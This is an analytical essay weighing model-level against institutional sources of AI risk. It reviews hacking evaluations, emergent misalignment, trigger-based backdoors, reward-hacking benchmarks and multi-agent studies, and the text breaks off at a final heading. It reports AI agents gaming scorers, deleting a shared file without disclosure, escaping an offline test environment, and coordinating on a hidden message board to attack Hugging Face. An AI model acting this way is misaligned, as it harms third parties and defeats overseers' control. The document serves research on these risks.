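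In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a slowdown is valuable largely because of the technical work people do during it.

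People can oversell laws just as they oversell software. Kentucky's law on risk scores, for example, raised pretrial release only slightly, and the changes faded. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who favour governance, warn that rules for AI may come too early, when there is too little evidence to make them work, or too late to prevent the harm. An international limit would also need a way to catch governments that cheat, and a treaty can't provide one just by requiring it.

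### Do alignment researchers think technique is enough?

The best-known AI organisations don't claim that technical alignment is enough by itself. Altman and Brockman write in their proposal that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. When Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles, in 2022, they acknowledged that it would also make harmful systems easier to train. Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, has argued that safety work needs a model of society.

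MIRI's statement comes closer to the view that critics attack, but it is ambiguous. MIRI says that development must stop until alignment is solved. This implies that a solution is necessary for going ahead, but readers can easily take it to mean that a solution would also be enough. The remedy MIRI wants for now is also a political one.

Another reader of Nielsen's essay took the stronger view, arguing that defences of the kind he prefers only buy time, while a truly aligned superintelligence would be a stable long-term solution. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that such a superintelligence would have to dissolve existing human institutions, which would resist. Anyone who accepts both points must pursue a very large political programme along with the technical one.

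So the charge of solutionism is mostly wrong about what leading developers and researchers say. Their statements are weaker evidence of what they do, since most of those quoted here run companies that profit from AI, and several wrote after a summer and autumn of alarming incidents. And under OpenAI's proposal, better safety techniques are one of the things that would let the limits rise, so technical success would still lead to more powerful AI.

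How a developer uses its resources would be better evidence of its priorities than its statements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, one of which is how a developer allocates its computing power. That could show how much goes to safety research compared with building more capable models. It would reveal little about the developer's support for legislation or public oversight, because that support takes hardly any computing power.

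## Why might catastrophic risk lie in the model itself?

Spending computing power on safety research makes the most sense if some dangers come with a model wherever people use it. The argument that they do has four steps. People can copy or steal a model's weights, and the copy keeps the model's capabilities. Some capabilities are dangerous in most places a copy could end up. Training can also give a model tendencies that appear in settings nobody trained it for. Harm may also come before a developer releases the model, or faster than institutions can respond.

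Someone can accept all four steps and still think that courts and customers matter. The claim is only that a researcher who studied the model's surroundings but not the model itself would miss a possible cause of catastrophe.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights are numbers in a file. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Someone who receives the file gets the model without the developer's staff, monitoring or terms of use.

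A thief who copied OpenAI's Astra model would get its trained refusals but not the company's account checks. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests, and in the company's jailbreak tests it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors those users more closely. Even the refusals might not last in a copy, since retraining can undo them cheaply, as Esvelt found with an open model, so a copy would keep the model's capabilities more reliably than its safeguards.

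A thief who steals a model file still needs expensive chips to run it and people who can connect it to useful tools. The theft is also a failure of the developer's security, and so an organisational problem, as a critic could point out, but fixing the organisation afterwards doesn't get the file back. Samsung could recall its faulty phones because most owners wanted a safe one, but a developer can't recall a model from a thief or from everyone who has legally downloaded published weights.

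A sufficiently capable model might also copy itself to other computers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes tests of whether AI can do this on its own. The institute describes the tasks as simplified, so a model that passed them might still fail against real security.

### Breaking into a hardened network

Copying a capability matters most if that capability is dangerous in many places. Hacking is probably the best-measured candidate. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately left a way in.

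The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 out of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

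The test doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. But the network was the same for all three models, so the model is the obvious explanation for the difference. The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. A model that can work out a new route is more likely to succeed on an unfamiliar network than one that has memorised a few tricks.

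Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. The network had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released version, but a thief with the weights would want the safeguards off too. The lack of defenders is a bigger gap, because a company may notice an intruder before much damage is done.

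Zero Energy is also just one setting. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several other sets of tests, including FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 49 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 15 |
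| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 |

The newer model did better wherever either model succeeded at all, so its advantage carries over to other tests. The size of the advantage doesn't, since it ranges from 15 to 49 points. (GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what models find difficult.)

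Developers can't easily leave hacking skill out of a model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks this skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Companies want those improvements for ordinary work.

The same skill helps defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the British technology ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes weekly sessions in which government staff used leading models to look for flaws in public code. So the capability isn't harmful in every setting, which makes it more like the faulty battery than a poison. People can live with it, but only if they know about it and everyone with a vulnerable network takes precautions.

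### Bad advice from a model that learned to write bad code

A model's risk might come from harmful tendencies as well as its capabilities. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that surprisingly narrow training can produce such tendencies. They further trained GPT-4o, then a leading model, on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

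As Betley and colleagues expected, the model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, the model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% in the more capable GPT-4.1.

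Betley and colleagues then tried to find out what caused the effect. Similar training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. So the flawed code was not enough by itself. They suggest that the model picked up the apparent intent of an assistant that inserts flaws into a user's program without saying so.

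This is good evidence that a change to the weights can affect behaviour far from the training task. A company that tested the model only as a programmer would have no reason to expect violent advice. But the setting still mattered, because misaligned answers became more common when the questions asked for a programming format, and some models that had seemed fine began to give them. Betley and colleagues also found that training could produce a model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. The tendency would be in the weights, but a tester who never used the trigger wouldn't see it.

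Other researchers have looked for the tendency inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present before the harmful training. Removing this pattern from the model's internal signals during that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Changing the model's internal activity could therefore cause or prevent the behaviour while the questions stayed the same. This is close to what "a property of the model" ought to mean, though results from one fairly small model may not apply to the largest ones.

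The property isn't uniform, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that the original 20% rate fell to 6% on a longer list of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe misalignment as broad but uneven. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. This suggests that some of the unevenness comes from the model itself.

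*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured misalignment rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The rate may also fail to distinguish a model that has become harmful from one that has become less capable. The paper therefore introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

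A harmful tendency can spread between models without anyone copying the weights. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a developer inspecting the data would have seen only harmless-looking numbers.

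In all these experiments, researchers set out to produce a misaligned model, usually with artificial data. A responsible developer wouldn't train an assistant to hide security flaws, but it might accidentally reward a model for cheating, because a program that checks whether a task is complete can have loopholes. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of cheating also led to emergent misalignment, which is a reason to find out how often released models cheat.

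### Who cheats on the same tasks?

The security startup Gray Swan published such a comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating could mean tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

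GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8%. Two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are imprecise (the uncertainty interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little. But imprecision can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, and neither can the scenarios, because every model faced the same ones.

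Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8%. Someone who used the organisation as the unit of analysis and asked only whether Google was a careful developer would have missed this difference. A customer choosing between these models needs to know about each one.

Safety covers several properties, and a model that rarely cheats can still lack others. Faisal reports that the ranking largely reversed on another of Gray Swan's tests, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test.

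The average can also hide differences between scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5, and so would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would find that the first model cheated far more often. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each environment, so customers can check for this.

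It is less clear what cheating on these tasks implies about catastrophic risk. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that low-stakes cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Emergent misalignment makes this plausible, since it shows that bad behaviour can spread. But the tracker's average cheating rate doesn't show how a model's behaviour changes as the stakes rise. A direct test would give the same models similar tasks with low and high stakes.

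Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe. The site says nobody has verified the reports. It also can't show how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post about agents that work as intended.

### Harm before release

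Much of the sociotechnical critique concerns what happens when people start using a model. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that waiting until then to address the risks may be too late. In ordinary product safety, a company builds a product, tests it, and then releases it or sends it back for more work. This suits a car's brake line, which can't hurt the public until the car is on a public road.

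Korzekwa gives two reasons why relying on tests doesn't suit advanced AI. First, a system that behaves well in tests may not keep doing so afterwards. In an old experiment with simulated evolution, a researcher tried to eliminate organisms that replicated too fast by measuring each new mutant in an isolated test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stopped replicating in it. Second, AI can do harm during development. A capable agent might escape its test environment by exploiting a weakness in the computer or manipulating a member of staff.

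In 2023 this risk was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. The following month, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes the agents' actions online as unauthorised.

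The incidents involved no customer misuse and are strong evidence that harm can come before a model's release. They are weaker evidence that the risk lies in the model alone, because a laboratory is also an institution and the escape required a weakness in the test environment. Better isolation might have stopped the same agents.

Institutions may also have little time to learn. The AI Security Institute measures an AI's hacking ability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated eight months. If a government takes two years to write a rule,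 the horizon becomes 8 times as long with a doubling time of eight months, and about 34 times as long with one of 4.7 months. The trend may not continue, but a government that waits to see how people misuse one generation of models could end up writing rules for much weaker models than those in use.

### Why do rules attach duties to models?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses more than one unit of analysis. It regulates AI systems for particular uses, such as hiring, and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models that could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks,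 report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

One reason to attach duties to the model is efficiency. If 5,000 companies build products on a model with a serious flaw, and each has a 90% chance of finding and fixing it, about 500 products will still have the flaw. The developer could fix it once for all of them, and has access to the weights and training data that most customers lack. Another reason is that models can be copied. Rules about use restrain only people who obey them, so the weights have to be protected before someone steals them.

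Developers' safety frameworks use similar reasoning. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The definition mentions no customer or product, so OpenAI can apply it before release. The AI Security Institute considers its Zero Energy results consistent with this rating for both Astra models.

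Once a model reaches the threshold, though, many of the precautions are outside the model. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users and still monitors them. It seems sensible that the model's capability determines when the developer's duty begins, while the developer can meet that duty by changing the model, the AI system or the rules for access.

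A legal definition can still miss the risk it is meant to cover. The number of training operations is only a rough proxy for capability, so equating it with danger would be the formalism trap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, which is the period Korzekwa worries about.

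### Separating the model from its setting

Critics can fairly reply to much of this evidence that researchers built the networks, wrote the scenarios and chose the questions. DSIT and NCSC likewise warn that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. Gray Swan also gave every model the same scenarios. That is the right way to compare models, but a test that holds the setting fixed can't show that settings matter little.

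In this invented example, two models each do the same kind of work in two settings. The table shows the share of runs in which each model cheats.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Average | 15.5% | 31.5% | 23.5% |

The model effect is the difference between the models' averages, 45 − 2 = 43 percentage points. The setting effect is the difference between the settings' averages, 31.5 − 15.5 = 16 points. The effect of the setting also depends on the model. Moving from setting 1 to setting 2 adds 2 points for model A but 30 for model B, so the interaction is 30 − 2 = 28 points.

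A company that runs model B 1,000 times in setting 2 would see 600 cases of cheating. Moving to setting 1 would cut them to 300, switching to model A would cut them to 30, and doing both would cut them to 10. The choice of model matters more here, but the setting is still worth changing, especially if the company can't switch models.

The interaction depends on how we measure it. The cheating rate triples for model A and only doubles for model B, although B's rises by many more percentage points. The odds of cheating (the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating) rise by almost the same factor, about 3.1 for A and 3.5 for B. Percentage points are better for counting incidents, but odds may be better for judging whether the two models respond similarly to the setting.

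Suppose a tester had tried only setting 1. Model A would have cheated in 1% of runs and model B in 30%, so the tester might conclude that model A was safer. But the tester would get the same results even if model A cheated in 50% of runs in setting 2 and model B in 5%, so testing one setting can't show whether the ranking reverses. The critics' evidence can have the opposite gap, because someone who studies one model in many workplaces has no other model to compare it with and can't show that the choice of model matters little.

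In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with the standard instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. The setting therefore had a large effect, but that effect depended on the model. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

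Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the code that measures success. Making the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed as many tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains manageable, so a score such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents which rarely cheat alone usually cheat after seeing a teammate do it.

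These studies don't give a general figure for how much of the risk comes from the model, and no study could, because the answer depends on which models and settings the researcher includes. If the models are nearly identical, or if every setting has the same loophole, the factor that barely varies will explain almost none of the differences.

Which number to use also depends on who chooses the setting. A hospital can estimate its own mix of tasks and check how a model behaves on them. A thief with a copy of the weights will look for the setting where the model is most useful for an attack, so the highest success rate in the row matters more than the average. Testers can't try every setting, so the highest rate they find is only a lower limit on the true maximum. The AI Security Institute accordingly describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor".

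As with the faulty battery, danger is easier to establish than safety. One realistic setting in which a model breaks into hardened networks is enough to justify protecting its weights. Knowing how much an alert security team reduces the danger would still help, because defenders can make their teams more alert even if an attacker has the model. The institute has begun to separate some of these conditions. It plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

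## Do autonomous agents make the model a better or a worse unit of analysis?

The models that broke into the Zero Energy network worked as agents. An agent is a model with software that lets it act over many steps with little help from a person. Agents might make the model more important to study, because fewer people stand between its output and the result, or less important, because an agent's behaviour depends on its software, its permissions and the other agents it deals with.

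### What an agent adds to a model

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by its model, role, tools, connections to other agents and first tasks. The role is a written instruction that sets out the agent's responsibilities. The tools let the model do things like read a file, run a program or send a message.

A loop connects these parts. Each agent has a queue of events, such as a new task or a message from another agent. The software adds the next event to the model's input and runs the model. If the output contains a tool call, the software runs the tool and gives the model the result. This repeats until the output contains no tool call, and the agent then waits for another event.

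An agent's memory is mostly the text that builds up in this loop, plus any files it saves. Its permissions determine what its tools can reach, so two agents with identical weights can have very different powers. In Srinivasan and colleagues' software teams, the project manager could only read the shared files, while the programmers could change them.

### Fewer people, more copies

A judge decides what to do with a risk score, but an agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody reviews. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are harmful, and a person who reviews every step stops 80% of those. A 50-step task then has about a 10% chance of doing harm. Without the reviewer, the chance is about 40%, and predicting it requires only the model's error rate.

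The other argument for studying the model is that one set of weights can act in thousands of places at once. If 10,000 agents run on different models, and each has an independent 1% chance of mishandling some new situation, about 100 will mishandle it. If they all run on one model that has a 1% chance of mishandling the situation everywhere, the expected number of failures is still 100. But there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 agents fail at once, which could overwhelm institutions that would cope with 100 failures.

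Copies of a real model don't behave quite so uniformly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents on the same model each chose where to send a request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. The agents tended to choose the same option. With OpenAI's Sol model, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the experimenters gave each agent in a group a different number, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number.

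These last two conditions used the same set of prompts but distributed them differently among the groups. The agents chose the most popular option almost equally often in both, 158 out of 216 times in groups with different numbers and 160 out of 216 in groups with a shared number. But nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed every job, while none of the groups with a shared number did. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would have seen almost no difference between the two conditions.

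### One agent against an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 assignments to single agents and to "AI organisations", teams of agents with different roles and a common goal. Both ran on the same model. Ten of the assignments asked for consulting proposals and drew on real cases in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, the client wanted to expand a regional bank and raise its profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued that aim through discriminatory lending and later faced a $335 million settlement. Of the other two assignments, one asked for software to recommend news articles and the other for software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

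An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 on ethical criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations, although the organisations did better on business goals. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points.

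The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager divided the work, and agents given narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. Some agents with broader jobs did raise concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed an approach that maximised misinformation. The agent whose approval was needed had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal anyway.

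Changing the model could nearly eliminate the ethics gap. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 reduced the gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.142 in the news task. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in organisations, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a team behaves well.

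Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 organisations with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on structure. Critics can cite this experiment against studying models alone, but it also found that a better model sometimes helped more than a different organisational structure.

### Who checks the whole program?

Srinivasan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, investigated what caused the gap and how to close it. They compared a single programming agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each arrangement.

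In their version of the sepsis task, the agents wrote a program that decided which of 100 test patients to treat. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Catching 27 cases, the minimum needed to reach 95%, costs $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The budget pays for only 14 treatments, so a program that stays within it misses at least half the cases.

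Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, which means about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator who had tested a Mythos team only on news would have greatly underestimated the gap on sepsis.

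The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. A programmer who writes one module may never run the whole program on real data, and may not think that fixing faults elsewhere is their job. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team remained after accounting for those three actions. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

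| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three actions account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This suggests that the actions caused much of it, but the experimenters assigned only the arrangements, so runs that included testing the program may have differed in other ways. The three actions explained the gap less clearly in the news task.

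The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document barely affected testing, and seems to have helped by making each programmer more cautious. Using both worked most reliably, though in the news task Opus 4.6 teams that used both were 8 points behind a single agent. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

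These remedies changed the team but not the model, which supports the critics. They also worked better than adding more checks. A reviewer who can reject one module still may not run the whole program, whereas the safety lead was responsible for running it and had the permissions to do so.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when agents work for different people who have to share something. In 77 scenarios, they compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

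In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams often did worse because many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

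The model still influenced how agents treated each other. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so the same tendency could help the group while wronging one of its members.

The best remedy depended on the setting. A team lead helped researchers share the budget. But when agents arranged group meals and trips, giving a lead sole control of the final order did no better than rerunning the failed cases. The usual problem there was timing. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The message nearly always went out before another agent placed the order, but it had reached that agent's model by then in only 47–67% of runs.

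A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while a plain rerun rescued 46%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Neither model was changed, so retraining them to be more considerate might have done little for a request they hadn't yet received.

In a simulated clinic, agents had to make room for urgent appointments by moving routine ones. Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time, and new instructions alone raised this to 95.3%. The agents were told not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on what relatives told them and to finish booking before ending the call. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time but didn't get the new instructions.

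### Does the order of speaking matter more than the model?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, make a much bolder claim. They argue that the way agents are connected determines whether a system is safe, and that the model's size and alignment don't. (Topology here means who sees whose output, and in what order.)

In one experiment, four agents with fixed roles assessed 5,760 artificial credit applications: a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each agent read the application and the earlier agents' opinions, and the last one decided. With the small Llama 3.2 3B model, the approval rate for the same applications ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible orders of the agents.

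Someone who tested only one order would have missed this result, but it doesn't show that the model is unimportant. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, approval ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, a spread of about 22 points compared with 59 for the smaller model. When the four agents gave separate opinions to a judge, the smaller model approved 98.3% of applicants and barely distinguished good credit from bad, while the larger model still distinguished them.

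Changing the order also changes who makes the final decision, so the spread may reflect authority as well as the influence of earlier opinions. The paper's main text gives narrower ranges than its full results. Both Llama models are old and weak by current standards, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current systems.

Bajaj and colleagues answer the alignment-centred view by arguing that a misaligned agent can't explain the variation, since the agents were identical in every order. That is true of the variation within one model, but a better model might still vary less, as their own comparison suggests.

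### Does alignment compose?

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". Not every property of the parts carries over to the whole. For example, a stack of light wooden planks is wooden but may be heavy.

A strict counterexample would be a misaligned team in which every agent was aligned. None of these experiments quite provides one, because none shows that its single agents were perfectly aligned. The definition of alignment also differs between experiments.

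| Experiment | What it treats as aligned or good | What it establishes about single agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Following the developer's published specification | They averaged 0.85 out of 1 from the AI grader and 0.72 from people, in a sample of 74 proposals |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Making the tradeoffs a single agent makes | It assumes that they are aligned |
| Paliskara and colleagues | A good outcome for the group; it doesn't measure alignment | Coordinators reached 64% and 32% of the best value with a shared budget |
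| Bajaj and colleagues | Having instructions to follow certain norms | It doesn't test whether they are aligned |

The conclusion also depends on what counts as an aligned part. A model may behave well alone but badly in a team. When the agents in Shen et al. stopped emailing a colleague who had raised an ethical concern, the agents themselves were arguably at fault. A developer could try to train that behavior out of a model, and some change between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two tasks.

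Other failures can happen without any agent behaving badly. A programmer in the sepsis team could write exactly the module the manager asked for and the system could still fail, much as the Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its parts all met their specifications. The nine agents that all chose the same option are an even clearer case, although they lost efficiency rather than safety. Better training might help here too, but someone still has to give the agents different information or make one of them responsible for the result.

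Großmann adds that aligning a whole team only moves the problem up a level, since even a well-aligned team has to deal with people and institutions outside it. This is a good reason not to treat the team as the final unit of analysis either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen outside a designed experiment. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examines what some of them did next. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts.

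OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents shared a service for installing software, and some found that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of those already established on the board when it began.

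Agents often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part and another that limited what it did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

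The other agents could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The agents seem to have joined for several reasons, not only because their peers did. METR had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program, 25 as assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help the group. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. Its analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it.

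### What each account explains

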